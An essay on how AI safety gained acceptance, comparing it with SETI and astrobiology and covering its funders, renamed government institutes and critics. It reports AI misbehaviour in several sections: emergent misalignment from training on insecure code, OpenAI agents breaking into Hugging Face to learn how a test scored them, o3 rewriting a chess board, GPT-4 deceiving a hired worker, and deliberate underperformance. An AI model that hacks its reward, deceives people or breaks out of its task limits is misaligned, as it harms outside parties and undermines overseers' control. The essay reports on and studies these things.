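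HRMS would probably have survived its first vote in 1998, but finishing would have been much harder because the search needed funding in about ten annual budgets. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each budget, and the years were independent, it would have had a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. At 95 percent a year, that chance rises to 60 percent. For an even chance of finishing, it would have needed about a 93 percent chance every year, including years when the deficit returned or a friendly administrator left.

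A different form of funding would probably have helped HRMS more than a later start. If NASA had paid for SETI through grants to universities in several states, as it did for exobiology, an opponent would have had no single project to cut. But a search that needs the same expensive receivers at a few large telescopes is hard to divide into many grants.

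## How AI safety has sought acceptance

AI safety began with a few philosophers and writers. Philanthropists paid for much of its early work, and it never depended on a single government program that a senator could cut from a budget. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether machines more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. No such machine existed, so they had nothing to experiment on, and critics could easily treat the subject as science fiction.

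### Killer robots and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, expressed those critics' view best in February 2015. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

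Ng added to the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, saying that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. He used it again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, this time about killer robots. According to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to other people starting a committee to study the danger, "but I don't want to be on it".

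Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars implies both that dangerous AI is centuries away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Either claim could be true without the other. Astronomers, for example, can do useful work on an asteroid that won't arrive for a hundred years. The comparison also depends on the danger building up slowly. Settlers on Mars would see their cities filling for decades before they ran out of room, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that there would be much less warning with AI.

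The press had meanwhile associated AI risk with robots, and often illustrated articles about it with a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on its makers. Safety researchers mostly feared a less dramatic failure, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers specified badly. SETI researchers had the same image problem, because people associated their work with flying saucers.

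The headline of Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) called Ng "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", implying that the people worried about AI were not. That was true of Bostrom, a philosopher, but not of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and shared Bostrom's concern.

Some politicians and commentators still dismiss the subject. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, published in October 2026, attributes claims of imminent attacks by rogue AI largely to "science-fiction anxieties". Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had attacked another company.

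It is harder to tell whether machine-learning researchers still face stigma for working on safety. The large surveys of AI researchers asked about the technology and its risks, but a researcher can think a risk is real and still look down on colleagues who study it. Hiring offers some indirect evidence. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning models at OpenAI, now heads AI safety at the American government's testing center. Respected researchers would be less likely to take such posts if their peers ridiculed them for it.

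A post in AI safety can carry a political risk instead. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started running the same center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If they are right, his removal is a reason to avoid working for a particular company, but it doesn't suggest that his colleagues laughed at his subject.

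### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

Three months after Ng's remark about committees, Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, answered his second argument without mentioning Mars. They described five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". Most of the paper's examples concern an imaginary cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
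|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if it earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone, because its owner can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

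None of this requires a machine more intelligent than people. But Bostrom also feared reward hacking, on a much larger scale. A system that controls its own reward has little reason to do what its designers wanted, and a more capable system would have more ways to gain that control.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was mostly a reframing of an existing worry. Philosophers had asked whether AI might destroy humanity, while Amodei and his colleagues used the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning to ask how engineers could prevent accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts 170 papers in the literature the first paper surveyed, so a student who took up one of the five problems already had work to cite.

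"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was fairly open about the link to more powerful systems. Its introduction predicted that the problems would become more important as AI advanced, so a funder who read it could not claim to have been misled.

The drawback of the reframing was that it made a smaller claim. A reader can agree that a robot might break a vase and still think human extinction is a fantasy. The definition of an accident also depended on the designer's intentions, so it excluded deliberate misuse and systems that hurt someone while working as their owners wanted.

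*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* tested three of the five problems against real cases. It found the vocabulary useful but incomplete, because real failures also involve the people and organizations around a system. Fixing a reward function, for example, does not stop a company from ignoring complaints.

### Experiments on models that already exist

Large language models gave AI safety researchers better opportunities for empirical work that yields results even if the field's central fear is mistaken. In 2016 they mostly worked with small simulations, but ten years later they could test systems that hundreds of millions of people used.

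Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide a good example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each one, the assistant wrote code with a security hole for a user and did not mention the hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a set of eight, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

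As a control, the team trained another copy on the same kind of insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for the code to teach a security class. That copy gave almost no hostile answers, so the bad code alone did not cause the change. The apparent intent behind it seems to have mattered.

The team had chosen the eight questions partly because they were revealing. On a broader set of questions that it had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The model also did nothing more than write disturbing sentences, so the 20 percent figure is not the chance that an AI will try to enslave anyone. But any company that trains models on its own data has a reason to care about the result, even if superintelligence never arrives.

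The same is true of testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, has co-written a paper on how to evaluate them. He told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake along the way. The field has changed a great deal since Bostrom's thought experiments, and skeptics of its most dramatic claims can now work in it.

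### Two governments drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025 both governments renamed them:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Date | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
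| New work or emphasis | Crime, with a new team on criminal misuse | Helping American industry, and assessing foreign AI |
| What stayed | Tests of advanced models; research on controlling them | Tests of advanced models; $10 million a year |

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is slightly contradictory. It quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

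Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that other programs in his department dealt with bias. He also warned that the danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, and said that the country must not ignore this. Although he had just taken "safety" out of the name, he was still defending the field's oldest and least fashionable worry.

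The institute's new name emphasized crime and national security, but its spending suggests that it was expanding its support for work on loss of control. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called the subject one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of our time. The fund made its first grants in February 2026.

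*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include any effort to reduce harm from AI, so that researchers judge work on bias or privacy on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines. By that standard, the British government made the AI Safety Institute's scope worse when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the turn toward defense because AI systems with security flaws can themselves endanger national security.

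The tone changed much more sharply in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It told the center to oppose burdensome foreign rules and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That phrase matters because the field of AI safety began with a risk that nobody could demonstrate.

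Carvao (2025) called the center's new name a sign of a deeper shift from reducing long-term risk to prioritizing innovation and speed. He was right about the government's priorities, but the center's daily work changed less than he implied. Its funding stayed at $10 million. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

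Measures unrelated to the center's name weakened it a year later. In May 2026 the White House made it take down an announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The officials took the risks seriously. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted security officials to have more say because the models had become so good at hacking.

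A third renaming followed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers exactly the technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence, so only the name changed. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

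Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that the order will confuse people who know that meaning. A center that dropped the word "safety" as unhelpful to industry now has this more speculative term in its name.

The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research. This is true of its model assessments, but not of all its work. On 24 November its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for public comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability an AI system gives a person, such as someone who wants to build a weapon.

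### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released its own brief investigation at the same time.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

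This closely resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and his colleagues described in 2016, except that the agents attacked a real company. It also counts against Ng's timetable, which put evil AI hundreds or thousands of years away. He could fairly reply that these agents were not evil, since OpenAI had set them a hacking task and they went outside the task's limits.

The break-in gave the field an example that any member of Congress could understand. It does not show that AI systems will escape human control for good, because people noticed these agents and stopped them. It was also not a controlled experiment like the one on insecure code, and outside investigators probably had to rely on OpenAI for most of their records.

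At a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the attack "underscores the urgency" of CAISI's mission, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. He thought the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that it could use more money.

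The attack strengthened a case that both parties were already making. In June, before the attack, the House science committee had unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte had also proposed the $100 million then but withdrew it, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have voted for it.

The government's guidance has a similar history. It builds on a workshop held in May 2026, two months before the attack. In October, the center and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents act without instructions and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work.

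### Who pays for the research

The field's main philanthropic funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In early 2025 it requested proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million.

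Support from a science agency also helped. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money, but researchers still gained the prestige of a federal grant.

AI companies' spending on safety research is harder to count because most of it goes to their own staff and computers. The companies can give researchers access to models that outsiders could not study, and they can also withdraw it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. An administrator's departure hurt astrobiology in much the same way, but OpenAI also made the systems its team was studying.

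Governments are now large funders too:

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Berkeley center, 2016 | About $5.6 million |
| National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | Safe learning systems, 2023 | $20 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Technical proposals, 2025 | About $40 million |
| UK institute and partners | Alignment Project, first round | £27 million |
| U.S. government | CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
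| UK government | AI Security Institute, per year | Roughly $80–90 million |

The last figure is an estimate from two comparisons. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts $15 million for the American center this year, including half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

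The Alignment Project has all these kinds of funder. The UK government says that £5.6 million of the project's £27 million came from OpenAI, with further money from Microsoft and others. The UK AI Security Institute also lists philanthropic funders. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and the first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, so the average grant was about £450,000.

Competition for the money seems to have been strong. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, which would mean about one in thirteen succeeded. The figure comes from a company blog about grants, so it deserves some caution.

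The companies whose models CAISI tests are among its strongest defenders, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money. They may sincerely want better tests, but a favorable government report also helps them sell their products. Because their agreements with CAISI are voluntary, the companies can withdraw from them. CAISI therefore depends on their goodwill and has a reason to soften its criticism.

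### Conferences, posts and opinions

In 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) called it a nascent community, though its workshops and panels had become regular events at the main AI conferences. Meeting there arguably suited a young field, because its members could present to people who would also review their papers and hire their students. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

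By then researchers were publishing a lot of relevant work in mainstream venues. *Mind the Gap!* analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The total includes work on bias and other present harms, so it overstates the size of AI safety as Bostrom would have defined it. As with astrobiology, some of the work may also be old research under a new label.

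AI researchers have become much less dismissive of concerns about advanced AI. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered a survey about the future of their field. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. About 70 percent of the 2023 respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

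The forecasts are shaky. The same researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, 69 years later than their equivalent date for tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The survey is better evidence that researchers no longer agree on "hundreds of years" than for any particular date. Respondents could also call for more safety research without having to do any themselves.

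Companies have started to include the field's central claim in legal documents. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public lists "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors. This is only a limited admission, since lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect the company from investor lawsuits. Still, a company's lawyers probably wouldn't have approved the phrase in 2015.

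### A close-knit field and its critics

Wider acceptance has brought closer scrutiny. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions to study how it forms its beliefs. Many of the field's members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

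They argue that these groups have merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Suppose a student reads a forum, takes its career advice, wins a prize from judges who write there, and then gets a grant from the philanthropist who funded the forum, the advice and the prize. A student who finds the main argument unconvincing will probably drop out early, and those who remain may mistake their agreement for evidence for it, even if everyone involved is honest.

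Transformer's report on CAISI shows how closely connected the people who fund AI safety and those who write about it can be. It argues that the center needs more money and authority, and it refers to the ideas of a managing director at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. The report is not an outsider's view, though Transformer discloses the funding in the article and the facts it reports may well be right.

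*Mind the Gap!* partly supports the charge that AI safety researchers are insular. It found that more than 80 percent of collaborations were within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. But this is equally true of the ethicists, and most scientists work mainly with people in their own specialty.

Ahmed and her colleagues studied people who believe in the risks, which cannot show whether the risks are real, just as Frank Drake's part in SETI's endorsements has no bearing on whether there are signals to find. The study by Ahmed and her colleagues also came out in April 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and before the British fund paid for alignment research by people in fields such as economics and mathematics.

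*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to criticism of the field by proposing a code of conduct. It accepts that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a small group has had an outsized influence on policy. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. People outside the field's networks could then check its claims.

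This would work well for studies like the one on insecure code, which other teams can repeat with their own models. It would have less effect on which questions get studied, because a philanthropist can fund transparent research on only the risks he already believes in. It also conflicts with what governments now want. Results about how well a model can hack or help build a weapon are among the most important in the field, and since June 2026 American officials have kept CAISI's assessments from the public.

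## Whether the lessons transfer to AI safety

AI safety funders began looking for lessons in the history of other fields about a decade ago. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied several young fields for Open Philanthropy, choosing them partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. He concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, often work.

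### What others have learned from older fields

Muehlhauser's most detailed case was bioethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. He estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thinks they were lucky to achieve so much.

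Cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future doctors can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) stayed small. Their advocates appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighboring fields, who then excluded them. According to a history written by a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this kept the fields small, since doubts about whether the technologies could work might be the whole explanation.

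His warning applies only partly to SETI. Its supporters also sought public support, but they got on well enough with astronomers to win their endorsement, and Congress still ended the program.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. It cites asteroid defense as evidence that policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even if it sounds laughable. It also warns that success often depends on support from people who stand to lose. Snodin asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, but AI safety is mostly about a technology that others are already developing.

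A few writers have connected AI with the search for alien life. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, recounts how the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might bring a civilization to a fatal crisis. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) argues that astrobiology and AI research face similar puzzles in trying to understand non-human intelligence. Neither work covers how a field wins acceptance, so the comparison below is new, and no one has had a chance to criticize it.

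### Is AI safety speculative in the same way?

SETI researchers have never had a confirmed signal to study, whereas AI safety researchers can study existing AI systems. Astrobiology is a closer match to AI safety. Astrobiologists can study rocks, microbes and planets but have no alien life to study, just as AI safety researchers can study models that misbehave but none that has permanently escaped human control.

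Failed searches are more useful in AI safety than in SETI. A company that tests a model for deception and finds none can use that result, but it goes out of date when the company releases a new model. The result is also less reliable if the model can recognize tests and behaves well only during them.

AI safety's boldest claims still concern systems that nobody has built. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* tries to bridge this gap by pairing each of thirteen ways a superintelligent system could go wrong with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. These cases are a fair reply to anyone who thinks the worries have no precedent, but they do not show that people would fail to stop such a system, just as a microbe in a salt lake does not show that life began on Mars. A list of disasters also leaves out the times when the same pattern did no serious harm.

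Charbonneau thinks SETI scientists projected their fears about Earth onto aliens, and a skeptic could accuse AI safety researchers of doing the same to future machines. Projection would explain where the fear came from, but it wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. SETI's founders had good reason to fear nuclear war, even if they were only guessing about wars on other planets.

Having something to study does not guarantee good evidence, either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers had live chimpanzees to study, including Washoe, who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan.

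The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues say that funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published.

They see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming:

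- **Anecdotes.** GPT-4 became famous for trying to deceive a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.
- **Missing controls.** One study found that models could underperform on purpose, but it had instructed or trained them to do so. The result might show only that models follow instructions.
- **Vague definitions.** A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, though they might simply have been bad moves.
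- **Loaded stories.** A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down sounds dangerous. One that wavers between recommending two desserts does not, even if the conflict in its instructions is the same.

The criticism is fair, but the team, which works at the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledges that it does not apply to every study. In the chess experiment, for example, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, and the team accepts this as hacking. The team says it wants better methods because it takes the risk seriously.

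The attack on Hugging Face a year later is evidence against part of the criticism, because nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. But it was one incident, and investigators can count the agents that joined in more easily than establish why they did.

The ape researchers' central claim seems to have been wrong, so they may have deserved to lose their funding. If AI safety researchers also exaggerate and lose their funding, the danger could still be real, and fewer people would be left to study it.

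### Different judges

HRMS needed approval from peer reviewers and then from Congress. AI safety research also needs approval from companies, which can adopt a safety method without a Senate vote or ignore one that every reviewer admires. Reviewers for machine-learning conferences influence which subjects students can build a career on.

Academics seem to have changed their minds about AI safety quickly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics regarded work on aligning AI with human values as "very fringe". Applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. SETI never had a comparable rush of students, though it also lacked comparable jobs to offer them.

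Many safety researchers nevertheless avoid peer review because they think it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Summerfield and colleagues found that none of the main articles they had cited as evidence of scheming had gone through formal peer review.

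*The role of academia in AI safety* argues it is time to make AI safety a respected academic field. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, by a critic of the field, says the field's contempt for academia hinders research that could convince skeptics. Muehlhauser's account of cryonics gives both some support.

A safety researcher could answer that academic approval didn't save HRMS, and that exobiology had more than thirty years to build up its laboratories. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years cannot wait that long. These are good reasons not to rely on academic approval, but outside checking is still worthwhile because reviewers catch mistakes that a senator or a company's customers would miss.

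SETI offers a useful precedent for checking claims faster. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) describes rules that SETI researchers adopted in 1989 and revised in 2010. The current version recommends checking a candidate signal with other SETI groups before announcing it. Astrobiology's later standards of evidence build on several of the same principles, although NASA had kept SETI out of astrobiology for years.

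AI safety researchers could similarly ask a second team to repeat an experiment before they publicize the result. The delay would be dangerous if a model were already causing harm, so they would need to warn its developer immediately and wait for the second team only before making public claims.

### Patrons with something to lose

NASA had some stake in the question of alien life, since the excitement over the Martian meteorite helped its budget, but it would have kept its other missions whether or not HRMS found a signal. AI companies, by contrast, pay for research that could show their own products to be unsafe.

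A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company reviewed research papers through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said most of their comments concerned how a paper would look, and that people avoided projects they might not be able to publish. He spoke anonymously, so readers can't easily check his account. If he is right, counting the papers OpenAI blocked would miss most of the review's effect on research. NASA's calls for proposals discouraged SETI research in much the same way, but those calls were public.

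Companies can also benefit from warnings about their own products. A product that might be dangerous sounds powerful, and Transformer accuses company leaders of using the danger as a reason to build it before less careful rivals do. So research that companies fund could overstate some risks and understate others.

AI companies do have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, and they control the systems that researchers most need to study. GCRI's finding about people who stand to lose suggests that AI safety may not succeed without the companies. But Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism, the free-market movement, succeeded mainly because its ideas benefited rich backers, and he doubts that its methods would work as well for causes without that advantage. By the same reasoning, companies should readily pay for safety research that improves their products, but they have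 less reason to fund research that might show they shouldn't release one.

Philanthropists can fill some of this gap because they don't need a model to sell well. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had provided more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Funding on this scale makes many researchers dependent on one organization's judgment. Transformer also depends on Coefficient Giving for funding, but still published this criticism.

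### Asking for money and asking others to slow down

SETI's supporters only asked Congress for money, about $12 million a year, whereas some AI safety advocates have asked AI developers to pause or stop their work. In March 2023, an open letter proposed a pause on giant AI experiments. Later that month, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "We need to shut it all down" in Time, arguing that a pause was not enough.

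A simple calculation shows why such a demand needs stronger evidence. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a harm of size H, which otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth its cost if p × H is greater than C, or if:

p > C / H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm would be $10 trillion. A $100 million research program is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.001 percent, but a pause that costs $100 billion is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 percent. Someone whose estimate falls between those figures could consistently support the research and oppose the pause. The real thresholds would be higher, because this calculation assumes that either measure would be certain to work.

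If H includes human extinction, it may be so large that almost any precaution seems justified. Many people distrust that kind of argument. *The role of academia in AI safety* warns that the focus on quantities can make newcomers feel they are being "Pascal mugged", or pressed to accept any demand because of a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Better evidence about p is therefore more likely to persuade them than a larger estimate of H.

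Most safety research needs only money and access to models, so its supporters can reasonably say that they are not asking for a pause. But the results can be used to justify one, and companies know this. GCRI points out that the fossil fuel industry tried to downplay global warming. Climate science is a better guide than SETI to what happens when a field's findings threaten a large industry.

### The price of acceptance

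Astrobiology gained support while often leaving out intelligent life. AI safety could gain support the same way, by studying biased or unreliable systems and leaving out catastrophic risk. The American government already prefers "demonstrable risks", a preference that tends to exclude harm from systems that don't exist yet.

Another possible cost of acceptance is that people may start using the field's name for other work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting improvements in what AI systems can do as improvements in safety. They tested how often common safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, would allow this:

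1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as math, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined each model's scores into one number. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It captured about 71 percent of the variation between them.
3. They ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and −100 percent means the reverse.

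Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
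| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with general ability than those tests did with one another on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

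That share depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the models are now more than two years old. A property can also be important even when the correlation is high. For example, people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, but companies will probably produce one without help from safety researchers.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they call alignment theory, which reasons from large future risks to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm". Their correlations show that some benchmarks are poor measures of safety progress separate from general capabilities. The correlations cannot show that reasoning about future systems is useless, and Ren and colleagues say speculation can help identify ways AI might fail.

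Safetywashing, or presenting other AI research as safety research, may have three causes. People assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. Astrobiologists want grants too, but if a geology study is relabeled as astrobiology, at worst NASA wastes a grant. Safety funding that makes AI systems more capable but no easier to control could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

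Safetywashing and leaving out catastrophic risk are separate problems. The weapons benchmark concerns a catastrophic risk, and it was among the benchmarks least open to safetywashing. A company could also talk constantly about catastrophe and still safetywash by reporting its progress on TruthfulQA.

The best argument for near-term work is that it builds methods researchers will need later. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* says that at least some work on current systems will probably help in some way to align artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's). Such work can also build the field and convince skeptics. The essay reports that a list of systems exploiting badly specified goals helped its author in conversations with doubtful specialists.

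That claim is so modest that it is almost certainly true, but it does not show that near-term work is the best use of money. Ren and colleagues suggest choosing problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. By that standard, in 2024 the sycophancy benchmark was a better place to start than TruthfulQA. The standard can mislead, because a problem might shrink for several generations of models and then return when a system becomes capable enough to hide it.

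### Which lessons survive

The differences between the fields leave some lessons much stronger than others:

| Lesson | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert approval does not protect a field by itself | High | One counterexample is enough, and HRMS provides it |
| Choose experiments whose results skeptics would also want | High | Exobiology did this with far less to study than AI safety has |
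| Have another team check a surprising result before publicizing it | High for accuracy, low for political support | Careful review did not save HRMS |
| Find several independent patrons | Moderate | Astrobiology suffered when Goldin left, but donors cannot replace access to a company's models |
| A visible example reduces ridicule | Moderate | The comet probably helped asteroid defense, but AI safety was gaining students before the Hugging Face attack |
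| A new name wins support | Low | Officials changed names and priorities together, so the effect of the name is hard to separate |
| Leaving out the most controversial subject is worth the price | Low | Astrobiology's growth does not show that it had to exclude SETI |

NASA included SETI in its astrobiology plans for several years without any known punishment from Congress, and Britain still funds research on loss of control through its renamed institute. Leaving out the controversial subject would also harm AI safety more than it harmed astrobiology. Astrobiologists have other ways to find out whether life exists elsewhere besides looking for radio signals, but AI safety researchers have to study how control might fail to learn whether people will keep control of very capable systems.
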